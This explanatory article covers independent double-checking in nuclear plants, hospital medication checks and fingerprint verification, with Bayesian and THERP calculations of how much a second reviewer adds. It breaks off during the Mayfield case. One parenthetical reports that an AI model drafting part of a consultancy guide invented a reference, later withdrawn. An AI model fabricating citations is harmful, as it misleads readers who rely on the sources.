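# Independent double-checking: when a second reviewer of human or AI work adds assurance

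## What makes a second check independent, and how much it adds

Independent double-checking is a safeguard in which one person or system (the lead) does a piece of work and another (the second reviewer) examines it before anyone relies on it. Nuclear operators use it when they set valves, hospitals when nurses prepare certain drugs, and forensic laboratories when examiners compare fingerprints. Developers now also ask one AI model to review another's answers, and courts expect a lawyer to take responsibility for a filing that an AI model drafted. In all these settings, the record usually ends with two signatures.

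The assurance a second reviewer adds is the amount by which their approval lowers the probability that the work is wrong. It depends on whether the reviewer would have refused to sign had the work been wrong, which the signed record does not show. A reviewer who would have signed either way adds no assurance. Organisations seldom measure how much assurance a second reviewer adds. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in high-hazard industries, observes that confidence in two-person and independent checks persists "despite a lack of evidence supporting their efficacy".

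### Kinds of check

The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), whose definitions Watson and Sides reproduce, took many of its ideas from commercial nuclear power. In independent verification, one person confirms the condition of a component, document or calculation while separated by time and distance from the person who put it in that condition. In concurrent verification, two people at the same place and time separately confirm a component's condition before, during and after an action, because a wrong condition would do harm. Peer-checking is a looser form of concurrent verification in which a colleague who knows the job stands by before and during the action and tries to prevent a mistake. The colleague sees the task afresh, but the person doing it is still supposed to check their own work.

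In an older standard, the Department of Energy (1993) explains why the verifier should work separately from the operator. A verifier who watches the operator read the procedure, look at the label, turn the valve and tick the box will naturally assume that all of it was done correctly, even if the operator misread the procedure or went to the wrong valve. A verifier who comes later, goes through the procedure alone and checks each label and valve position will probably find the mistake.

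For judgements such as a diagnosis or a fingerprint comparison, the reviewer's distance from the lead matters less than whether the reviewer knows the lead's result. In the sense that applies across all these fields, a check is independent when the reviewer reaches a result without knowing the lead's and only then compares the two. An organisation can enforce this by blinding the reviewer, which means hiding the lead's decision until the reviewer has made one.

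The opposite of an independent check is what health care calls a primed check, in which the reviewer hears or sees the lead's result first. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a guide by the consultancy Human Reliability, gives the example "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The reviewer now expects to find morphine 5 mg. Watson and Sides describe the same fault in industrial procedures. The first person passes on information before the check, and the second forms a false expectation and misses the error. Time and distance do not prevent this. A verifier who returns the next morning with the lead's completed worksheet is still doing a primed check.

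The label on a form does not reliably show which of these checks took place. Human Reliability lists three current meanings of "double check", including the same person looking twice, and notes that some people say "independent verification" when they mean a check by one person alone. In work for a British nuclear operator, Watson and Sides found widespread differences in how staff understood the key terms.

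A concurrent check, in which the verifier watches the lead at work, can prevent errors that a later check would only reveal. The Department of Energy gives the example of a jumper, a temporary electrical connection. A technician who fits or removes the wrong one could shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system, and a verifier who arrived an hour later would only confirm the damage. So the operator and verifier each identify the component on their own and agree on the action, and then the verifier watches the operator carry it out. Watson and Sides complain that people often confuse checks meant to prevent an error with checks meant to reveal one. A check that reveals an error helps only if there is still time to correct it.

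A reviewer who watches the lead carry out a procedure checks only the execution. If the lead wrongly decided beforehand that valve 12 had to close, a reviewer following the same sheet will correctly confirm that the lead closed valve 12. To test the reasoning as well, the reviewer has to work out which valve should be closed without using the sheet.

Even for execution the evidence is thin. Human Reliability summarises a 2023 systematic review by McMullan and colleagues, who looked for quantitative studies of two-person checking in high-consequence industries outside health care. They found nine, and no evidence in them that two people detect more errors than one. In three studies of chemical manufacturing tasks, pairs cross-checked the automation less than individuals did and caught fewer of its failures. Most of the studies were small and used university students, so they do not show that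 checking in pairs is useless on a real plant. (The consultancy drafted part of its guide with an AI model and had to withdraw a reference that the model had invented, so its summaries call for some care.)

### How much an approval is worth

We can measure assurance by comparing how likely the reviewer is to approve correct work with how likely they are to approve incorrect work. The wider the gap, the more assurance an approval provides.

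Suppose a lead is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer who really checks the work misses 20% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the good work. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The reviewer approves 855 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so about 2.3% of the 875 approved pieces are wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The reviewer also wrongly sends back 45 good pieces.

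Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to remember. Before the review, the odds are 9 to 1 that a piece is right. The reviewer approves right work with probability 0.95 and wrong work with probability 0.20, so the likelihood ratio for an approval is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 42.75 to 1 that an approved piece is right, or a 2.3% chance of error.

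Suppose the same reviewer, short of time, signs half of the pieces, chosen without regard to quality, without looking at them. All 50 errors in that half pass. In the other half, 10 of the 50 errors pass, the same rate as before. The reviewer has approved 60 wrong pieces and, on average, 877.5 right ones, so the chance of error after approval is 6.4%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 4.75 to about 1.6, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. If the reviewer signs everything unexamined, the ratio is exactly 1 and the chance of error stays at 10%.

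A single approved form looks the same whichever of these reviewers signed it. Over many forms, the careful reviewer approves 87.5% of the pieces, the half-careful one about 94%, and the one who never looks 100%. But a high approval rate may equally mean that the lead does good work.

The lead's own error rate also matters. If the careful reviewer checks the work of a lead who is wrong in 30% of cases, 8.3% of the approved work is wrong, which is not far below the first lead's error rate without review. An organisation that lets the quality of first drafts slip because "someone checks it afterwards" can lose most of the benefit of the check.

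### Agreement that would have come anyway

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out the general form of this problem in *Experts*. He asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to count how many other experts are on each side. His counter-example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give an outsider no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru alone. This holds even though every follower is as reliable as the guru, because they all hold the same beliefs. A reviewer's record of being right therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer adds anything.

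Goldman made the argument with likelihood ratios. Let H be the hypothesis, X the event that the first expert believes it, and Y the event that the second expert does. The evidence from the first expert alone has the strength

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

The evidence from both together has the strength

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)].

Only the two terms containing Y reflect what the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, both terms equal 1 and cancel, which reduces the second expression to the first. In the worked example, H is "this piece of work is right", X is the lead's signature and Y is the reviewer's. The two Y terms are 0.95 and 0.20, which gave the ratio of 4.75.

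The terms cancel whenever they are equal, whether at 1, 0.80 or 0.40, so the follower need not be blind. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for an expert who is just as likely to agree with the first expert when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

Rejections alone don't show that a review adds assurance, though managers may take them as a sign that reviewers are paying attention. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who rolls a die before each exam question, copies his neighbour's answer on anything but a six, and writes the opposite on a six. If the neighbour is reliable, the student will usually be right, but his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen the neighbour's. Similarly, suppose a reviewer rolls a die for each piece of work and rejects it only on a six. If 900 pieces are right and 100 are wrong, he would approve about 750 of the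 right ones and 83 of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved piece is wrong would be 10%, the same as before the review, despite about 167 rejections.

A second expert's agreement counts only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach a conclusion without relying on the first, like a separate eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first one's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. On this account partial independence is enough, so a reviewer can read the lead's reasoning and still add assurance, provided the reviewer could have refused to agree after reading it.

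Other philosophers think even this concedes too little to the follower. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection rests on what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to tell who is an expert. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name, finds the objection persuasive. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese, retell Coady's example of sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record and accept the forecast without doing any calculations themselves. These people may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, and if so, their acceptance is some evidence that the forecast is right.

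Suppose that the 10% error rate in the worked example is an average across two equal-sized groups of leads, one wrong in 5% of cases and the other in 15%. A countersigner knows which group each lead belongs to and signs only for the better group, without opening a file. The chance of error in the work she signs is 5%, half the average, even though she has checked nothing. But her signature adds no assurance for a reader who already knows that the lead belongs to the better group, because it gives information only about the lead and not about the piece of work. For that reader, the chance of error was already 5% before she signed.

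Barnett reaches much the same resolution in his answer to Jennifer Lackey, who argued in 2013 that dependent opinions tend to keep some weight of their own, depending on how one person relies on the other. Barnett's recurring example is a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth. Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he merely parrots hers. But his agreement does seem to support the answer if he depends on her autonomously, because he double-checks her solution or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic.

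Barnett keeps the principle that a completely dependent opinion counts for nothing, and redefines complete dependence. One opinion depends completely on another if an informed observer could have predicted it with certainty, in advance, from the other. He then goes through the versions of the case:

- Chad goes over every copied answer but, as the observer knows, never changes one. His agreement is predictable and adds nothing.
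- Chad has a 50% chance of finding a mistake when there is one. His agreement is no longer certain, and it adds something. In the worked example a reviewer like this, who never rejects good work, would bring the chance of error from 10% to 5.3%.
- Chad vets Beth's ability and then copies her. If the observer does not yet know how the vetting turned out, the copied answer reveals it and so has some value. If the observer already knows, the copied answer adds nothing, and Chad could have stayed at home on the day of the exam.

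On this reading, Goldman, Coady and Lackey disagree less about second reviewers than they seem to. Coady and Lackey are right that a reviewer who relies on the lead can still provide information. But a predictable approval provides none to someone who already knows how the reviewer works and whom the reviewer trusts, as an organisation looking at its own review process usually does.

One reviewer's verdict can be predictable from another's even when neither has copied. Barnett imagines millions of people who have never met but who all judge a chick's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. If they all call a bird male, an observer should be 90% confident that it is, the same as after hearing from one of them, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted the other verdicts from the first. Preventing these judges from seeing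 one another's verdicts would not make their agreement stronger evidence.

Agreement alone does not prove dependence, however. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time because both tend to find the truth. Barnett therefore defines complete independence with the truth held fixed. If the proposition is true, one person's answer does not change the probability of the other's, and the same holds if the proposition is false. For a second reviewer, the false case matters most. The question is whether the reviewer is more likely than usual to err on the pieces that the lead got wrong.

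Independence also does not guarantee a good check. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, disputes Finnur Dellsén's proof that, other things being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that a more dependent and a less dependent group are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, this assumption means that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the two groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false, the result reverses. Wright concludes that no purely formal proof is possible, and that any argument for independence has to be based on how the experts reason. He argues that experts with different skills and knowledge challenge a hypothesis from more directions. Ten identical experts who decide separately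 would come closer to checking the same evidence ten times.

A blinded reviewer who guesses adds no assurance, despite being completely independent of the lead. The reviewer in the worked example is useful because a miss rate of 20% is acceptably low. Independence only keeps that rate from rising on the pieces the lead got wrong.

### Dependence in human-reliability analysis

When a safety case for a nuclear plant multiplies one person's error rate by a checker's miss rate, it treats the two failures as independent, which can make the estimated risk far too low. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann proposed a correction in their 1983 handbook of human-reliability analysis for such plants, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes THERP as the typical way to treat dependence in the field.

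The analyst starts with a basic miss rate N, the probability that the reviewer would miss an error if the reviewer's performance did not depend on the lead's. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence and uses a formula to convert N into a conditional miss rate, the probability that the reviewer misses the error given that the lead has already made or missed it. The last column of the table shows the result for the worked example.

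| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | With N = 0.2 | Chance of error after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 2.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.31 | 3.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10% |

The figure of 0.60 for high dependence equals the miss rate of the reviewer who signs half the pieces unexamined, because the formula (1 + N)/2 describes a reviewer who lets every error through in half of the cases and misses a share N in the other half. In the same way, the formula for low dependence corresponds to signing one case in twenty unexamined, and the formula for moderate dependence to one in seven. The handbook's formulas cover only missed errors, so the last column also assumes that unexamined good work passes, as the earlier calculation did.

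On this reading, the formulas imply a minimum miss rate. Even a reviewer who would never miss an error when working alone (N = 0) misses half of them under high dependence, about 14% under moderate dependence, and 5% under low dependence. Training the reviewer or buying a more capable reviewing system lowers N but doesn't change this minimum.

These numbers depend on expert judgement and are not measured constants. An analyst chooses the level of dependence by considering such things as how close the two tasks are in time and place and whether the same people do both, and the spacing of the five levels is also a matter of judgement. Two competent analysts could rate the same pair of signatures "moderate" and "high", which would move the estimated chance of error after approval from 3.5% to 6.4%. The formulas are useful for showing how quickly modest dependence reduces the value of a check,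 but they cannot establish how much dependence a given workplace has.

Adding reviewers does not remove the need for independence. A third reviewer with the same rates as the careful second one, and independent of both earlier reviewers, would reduce the chance of error from 2.3% to about 0.5%. A third who signs because two others already have leaves it at 2.3%. Human Reliability repeats a story about a site that kept adding checks of one error-prone step until it had seven. A group did all seven together, and each person presumably trusted the others to look. The author admits that the number of checks may be exaggerated.

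### Deference, shared method and correlated errors

A conditional miss rate of 0.60 can come about in quite different ways, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reviewer shows deference when they approve a conclusion because the lead reached it, or because they trust the lead, even though their own check does not support it. Watson and Sides found that people at the nuclear operator might not raise a concern when checking a more senior colleague's work. They also found a related habit of assuming that somebody else would spot any error. Hiding the lead's identity and result from the reviewer directly counters deference.

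A shared method is an instrument, procedure, assumption or source of information on which the lead and the reviewer both depend. When they share a method, the reviewer may work hard, in another room and without knowing what the lead found, and still repeat the lead's error, as the chick-sexers do. For example, if both use the same miscalibrated gauge, the reviewer can read it honestly and still get a wrong value, and only a different gauge will expose the fault.

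Two parties' errors are correlated when they fall on the same items more often than chance would produce. Deference and shared methods both cause this, but it also happens without them, because some items are hard for nearly everyone or because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Experiments with separately written computer programs have found such correlated errors. Suppose the lead and the reviewer each solve every problem from scratch and each get 10% wrong. By chance alone, both would be wrong on 1% of the problems. If both give the same wrong answer on 5%, the reviewer confirms half of the lead's errors, however carefully the two were kept apart. This can't be detected from their separate accuracy figures, which are still 90%. To measure it, someone has to use problems with known answers and count how many of the lead's errors the reviewer approves.

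## Two nurses checking one dose of medicine

Hospital researchers have measured what a second nurse adds by planting errors in doses of medicine and comparing how many one nurse finds with how many two nurses find. They have also observed what nurses on wards do when the rules call for a double check. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy without testing whether it reduced errors on a ward.

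Under the usual rule, two nurses separately confirm the "five rights" (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time) before one of them gives the dose. A children's hospital in Sydney, where Johanna Westbrook's team did much of its work, had a more detailed policy. The second nurse had to check the prescription, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and any fluid used to dilute it, the calculation, the prepared medicine and the child's identity. The first nurse stayed in the room, but neither was to tell the other any details before or during the check.

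### What nurses do on the ward

Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of the hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave without seeing the prescription. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the records with the patients' charts. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, but did not count doses given early or late. The rates below are so high because this definition is broad.

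The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%) the check was primed, which here means that one nurse gave the other information in at least one step. Anyone auditing only whether two nurses took part would have counted these checks as compliant. The remaining 231 doses (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

Where the policy required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they did one and 71 when they did not. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. This range is compatible with either no benefit or a fairly useful one. The severity of the errors did not differ clearly either. The whole study contained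 only 43 independent checks, so the researchers had to combine them with the primed ones. Their result is therefore about primed checking, and they could not test whether independent checks work.

For another 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check. They asked for one on 416 of these doses and made 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 when they worked alone. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower, and the potential harm was also lower. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so if the checks did prevent errors, primed checks must have prevented most of them. A nurse who calls a colleague over because a dose looks odd gives the colleague a specific question to answer. But the nurses who chose to double-check also tended to be newer to the job and less likely to be doing two things at once,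 and an observational study cannot fully separate the effect of the check from the effect of doing one thing at a time.

The Sydney policy set out the process step by step with a flow chart, so poor drafting does not explain the 1% figure there. Instructions elsewhere are less detailed. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, all of which required a double check for at least some drugs. Fifty-two required the check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do it or why independence matters. They also surveyed medication safety officers, who oversee the reporting of drug errors. Of the 48 who replied, 4% said that practice always followed the policy and a third said that it did so some of the time. One officer suspected that priming was common.

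*Independent Double Checks*, 2019 guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, cites a survey in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Pfeiffer (2020) describes a joint procedure, also called double-checking, in which one nurse reads the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label, and then they swap. This check isn't independent, because the second nurse hears what the label should say before checking it.

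Time pressure also makes independent checking harder. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time spent finding a colleague. The researchers estimated that this added up to about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded work areas and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons why nurses skip or shorten checks.

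### The argument over the evidence

Before the Sydney results appeared, Koyama and colleagues, including Westbrook, reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019; in print 2020). They found 13 studies and rated three as good. Of those three, one showed significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one showed no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking.

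ISMP replied in September 2019 with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP accepted that most of the studies were weak, but counted both good studies of effectiveness as favourable. It also said that all seven studies comparing the two methods had found fewer errors with a double check. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the studies were too small to give a clear result, and a difference that could be due to chance would still favour one method. ISMP also said the reviewers believed double-checking had been shown not to work, but they had said only that the evidence was insufficient.

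Its better point was that more than half of the studies looked at checks on every kind of drug, and most did not distinguish independent checks from primed ones. ISMP recommends that hospitals reserve independent double checks for a few tasks where a mistake could do grave harm, and do them properly. A poor result for hurried, primed checks of every drug is not strong evidence against that proposal.

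One of the good studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to check drugs either singly or together in a simulation of an adult patient with sepsis. When the error was a wrong vial, all of the double-checking pairs noticed it, compared with 54% of the single-check group. When the error was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed it, compared with 2 of the 22 in the single-check group. Double-checking helped in both cases, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the dosing error.

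Comparisons on real wards have usually found much smaller differences. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an early comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

### A trial that made the checks independent

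This evidence had not settled whether independent checks work when nurses actually do them. In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised trial that tested this in simulation. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and put them in pairs for 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair checked sets of medicines containing planted errors, using single checking for some sets and independent double-checking for others. The researchers randomised both the order of the two methods and the medicine sets. The 1,160 doses gave 640 chances to detect an error.

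Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and nurses double-checking independently detected 77.7%. After adjustment, the detection rate with double-checking was 11% higher in relative terms, with a confidence interval from 1% to 21%. All of the benefit came from nurses with at least five years of clinical experience, who detected 63.2% alone and 82.5% with double-checking. Nurses with less experience detected 73.0% alone and 67.0% with double-checking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

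If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and the two nurses' misses are independent, both will miss the same error 0.337 × 0.337 = 11.4% of the time, and together they will detect 88.6%. The pairs actually missed 22.3%. The conditional miss rate, meaning the share of the first nurse's misses that the second nurse also missed, was therefore about 66% (22.3 ÷ 33.7). This is almost exactly the 67% given by the "high dependence" formula from nuclear safety analysis. The table repeats the calculation for each group.

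| Nurses | Detected alone | Detected with double-checking | Expected from two fully independent nurses | Implied conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 66% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 48% |
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | over 100% |

The last two columns were calculated from the trial's published percentages and were not reported by the trial itself. The calculations assume that an error counted as detected if either nurse caught it, and that the first nurse in a pair was as careful as a nurse working alone. The results are also imprecise. The conditional miss rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%, based on the ends of the confidence intervals for the two overall detection rates.

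A conditional miss rate can't exceed 100%, so something in the calculation for the less experienced nurses must be wrong. One explanation is chance, because the fall from 73.0% to 67.0% was not statistically significant. The other is that the first nurse did worse in a pair than alone, and the researchers found evidence of this.

### Trying less hard in a pair

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a task because they share it with someone else. To look for it, the researchers compared how well nurses detected errors when checking alone and as the first of two checkers. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors alone. They caught 73.0% alone, so they would have caught roughly 58% as first checkers. The second nurse would then have to catch about another 15% of the errors for the pair to match one nurse checking alone.

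Westbrook writes that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. Since the pairs detected more errors overall, the figure must describe an individual nurse within a pair. If it applies to first checkers generally, they detected about 60% of the errors, and the second nurse missed about 55% of the errors the first had missed, rather than 66%. In that case, part of what looked like dependence between the two nurses was the first nurse performing worse in a pair than alone.

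A lower detection rate does not prove lower effort, because working with a colleague can also be distracting. Chemical-plant experiments like those in McMullan's review give more direct evidence about effort, because the researchers counted each participant's checks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes an experiment in which people in pairs reduced their checking so much that the two together checked no more of an automated system's decisions than one person working alone.

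Even when two nurses check a dose without sharing information, each can loaf, taking less care because the other is checking too.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

The gap between 77.7% and 88.6% could arise even if neither nurse loafed or deferred to the other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose any nurse catches 95% of the easy errors and 37.6% of the hard ones, and half of the planted errors are of each kind, so that the average is still 66.3%. Two nurses working independently would both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and about 39% of the hard ones, so together they would detect about 80% of all errors. In this invented example, the difference in difficulty alone accounts for most of the gap.

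ISMP makes a related distinction between errors that start with the person and errors that start with the surroundings. If one nurse makes a mistake in a calculation, a second nurse doing the same calculation will rarely make the same mistake. But if two drugs come in nearly identical packaging, the second nurse picks up the same confusing box that misled the first. ISMP warns that double checks often fail to catch this second kind of error, even when the nurses work independently. Changing the packaging would do more to prevent these errors than adding a third nurse.

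Patient Safety Solutions' *What is the Evidence on Double Checks?* (2012) repeats a calculation by ISMP's Canadian counterpart in which an independent double check cuts an error rate of 5% to 1 in 400. The calculation multiplies 5% by 5%, which assumes that the two checks are fully independent. ISMP writes that a double check can cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%, based on studies in which double checks caught up to 95% of errors. The 95% results in its table come from pharmacy work, and the same table includes much lower figures from bedside simulations. If the second nurse missed 66% of the remaining errors, as the 2026 trial implies, an error rate of 10% would fall only to 6.6%.

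### Deferring to a colleague

Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) drew on 991 reports of drug errors and 40 interviews with staff at a hospital in northern England. In the reports, errors had got through despite double-checking, and the people who followed them up did not appear to have investigated why the check had failed. In the interviews, 34 of the 40 participants discussed double-checking at length and thought it inconsistent. Armitage grouped the problems they described as deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

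In the interviews, as Patient Safety Solutions describes them, staff deferred to experience and reputation as well as formal rank. A new member of staff might defer to someone who had worked there for years, and others deferred to a colleague known for quick mental arithmetic. Even a well-earned reputation can make the check useless, because nobody will question the rare mistake of a colleague who is nearly always right. "Automatic processing" included one person reading out each item while another nodded.

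The nurse who prepares the drug can also defer to the nurse who checks it. Discussing the trial by Douglass and colleagues, ISMP acknowledges cases in which an inexperienced nurse suspected an error and a more experienced second nurse talked the first out of acting on it. In these cases the double check was worse than no check, because the second nurse's reassurance removed a correct doubt that might have led a nurse working alone to stop and look up the dose.

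The 2026 results suggest that seniority was a poor reason for such confidence, at least in that simulation. Working alone, the less experienced nurses caught 73.0% of the errors and their more experienced colleagues caught 63.2%, a difference Westbrook describes as significant. Junior nurses who deferred to senior colleagues because of their experience would often have been deferring to the person less likely to notice an error.

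If the two nurses did their checks at different times and in different places, the second could in theory not know who did the first. Patient Safety Solutions doubts that this is realistic, because so few staff are on duty at once that each nurse will usually know who the other was.

### Telling the second nurse what to look for

A simulation at a Canadian hospital tested whether a revised checklist could improve the second check. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit each checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed. Other actors played patients who kept interrupting. Each nurse used the unit's existing checklist for seven pumps and the revised one for the other seven.

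The existing checklist had a note at the top about checking the patient's armband, which nurses routinely ignored. The revised checklist made the check a step to complete, in which nurses compared the name and record number on the armband with the drug label. Detection of wrong-patient errors rose from 3 of 20 (15%) to 16 of 20 (80%). The sample was small, but the difference was large. Nurses using the old checklist missed most of these errors because they did not look at the armband.

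The researchers had also tried to make the check more independent. The original form was meant to make the second nurse copy the settings from the pump before looking at the prescription. But its first items, the total dose and the duration of the infusion, appeared only on the label and the prescription, so nurses looked there first and already knew what the pump should show. The revised form started with the pump's settings, in the order the pump displayed them. The detection rate for pump errors was already high, and this change did not improve it. The researchers thought they had only moved the problem, because a nurse who had just copied a wrong setting might now expect to see it on the prescription, and so misread the prescription.

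The revised form also had a large "STOP!" prompt to consider whether the order made sense given everything the nurse knew. Nobody using either checklist caught any of the planted clinical errors, in which the prescription itself was inappropriate for the patient. Comparing a pump with a label tests only whether the nurses carried out the doctor's order. The general prompt to think critically did not lead anyone to work out the correct order from the diagnosis and treatment protocol.

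ISMP gives an example of how several checks can still leave such a gap. Before chemotherapy, the prescriber may calculate the patient's body surface area, the electronic record recalculate it, a nurse practitioner confirm it and several pharmacists check it again, yet nobody verifies that the drug belongs to this day of the treatment cycle. ISMP would drop the nurse's further calculation of the surface area and add an independent check of the treatment day, preferably in the pharmacy. For confirming the patient, drug and dose at the bedside, it considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse.

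### Keeping, limiting or dropping the rule

Westbrook argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when to ask for a second check. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. She also cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive-care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. The researchers saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is reassuring about common problems, but catastrophic drug errors could easily be too rare in one unit for the study to detect a change.

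Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a $5 million grant for Westbrook to replace double-checking with a strengthened single check in ten Australian hospitals. In England, the *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) describes a feasibility study of removing unnecessary double checks. Westbrook's group has produced much of the evidence against the current rule and now leads the Australian effort to replace it, so results from other teams will be particularly useful.

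ISMP and Westbrook both oppose double-checking every dose, but they differ over who should decide which doses get a second check. ISMP wants hospitals to decide in advance, by working out where an error would do most harm and whether a second person could catch it. Westbrook would leave more of the choice to the nurse at the bedside, and the lower error rate with voluntary checks in Sydney gives her some support. But a nurse who has misplaced a decimal point and feels sure of the answer will not ask for a check, which is a strong reason to keep the second check compulsory for drugs such as intravenous insulin.

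## The Mayfield fingerprint and blind verification

Fingerprint laboratories have a rule much like the one for high-risk drugs. A second examiner must confirm a match before the laboratory reports it. In 2004 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) followed this rule and still identified the wrong man. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, spent two weeks in jail because three FBI examiners said a fingerprint linked to a terrorist attack was his. A court-appointed expert then agreed with them. The fullest account is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, whose investigators interviewed about 70 people and consulted three fingerprint examiners from outside the FBI.

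### How examiners compare prints

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves on an object, and it is often smudged or incomplete. Examiners compare it with a known print, taken deliberately and usually with ink. They look at the overall pattern of the ridges, the points where a ridge ends or splits, and sometimes tiny details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes this work as a series of subjective judgements with few standardised criteria.

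American examiners use a procedure called ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, the examiner studies the latent print alone and decides which features are real and whether there are enough of them to work with. In the comparison, the examiner puts the latent print beside a known print and checks whether the features agree in type, position and the number of ridges between them. In the evaluation, the examiner decides whether the same finger made both prints, different fingers did, or the evidence is inconclusive. Then another examiner verifies the result.

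Examiners analyze the latent print first so that they decide what it shows before a suspect's print can influence them. In 2004 the FBI did not require examiners to write this analysis down. It did require a second examiner to verify every match, but the verifier knew that a colleague had already declared one, so the check was not blind.

Examiners also followed a "one discrepancy rule", under which a single difference between the prints ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation, such as a smudge.

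### From Madrid to Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag held detonators and had two usable fingerprints on it, and the police sent images of the prints to other countries through Interpol. According to the Inspector General's chronology, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint units, marked seven features on one of the prints and ran a computer search of databases covering more than 47 million people.

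The search of the criminal file produced 20 candidates, and Mayfield's left index finger ranked fourth. His prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager, on a charge that was dismissed. On 16 March Green began to think this finger matched and asked his unit chief, Michael Wieners, to look at the two images on the screen. Wieners said the comparison looked good. Green completed his examination, declared a match and, as was usual in the unit, stopped comparing the other candidates.

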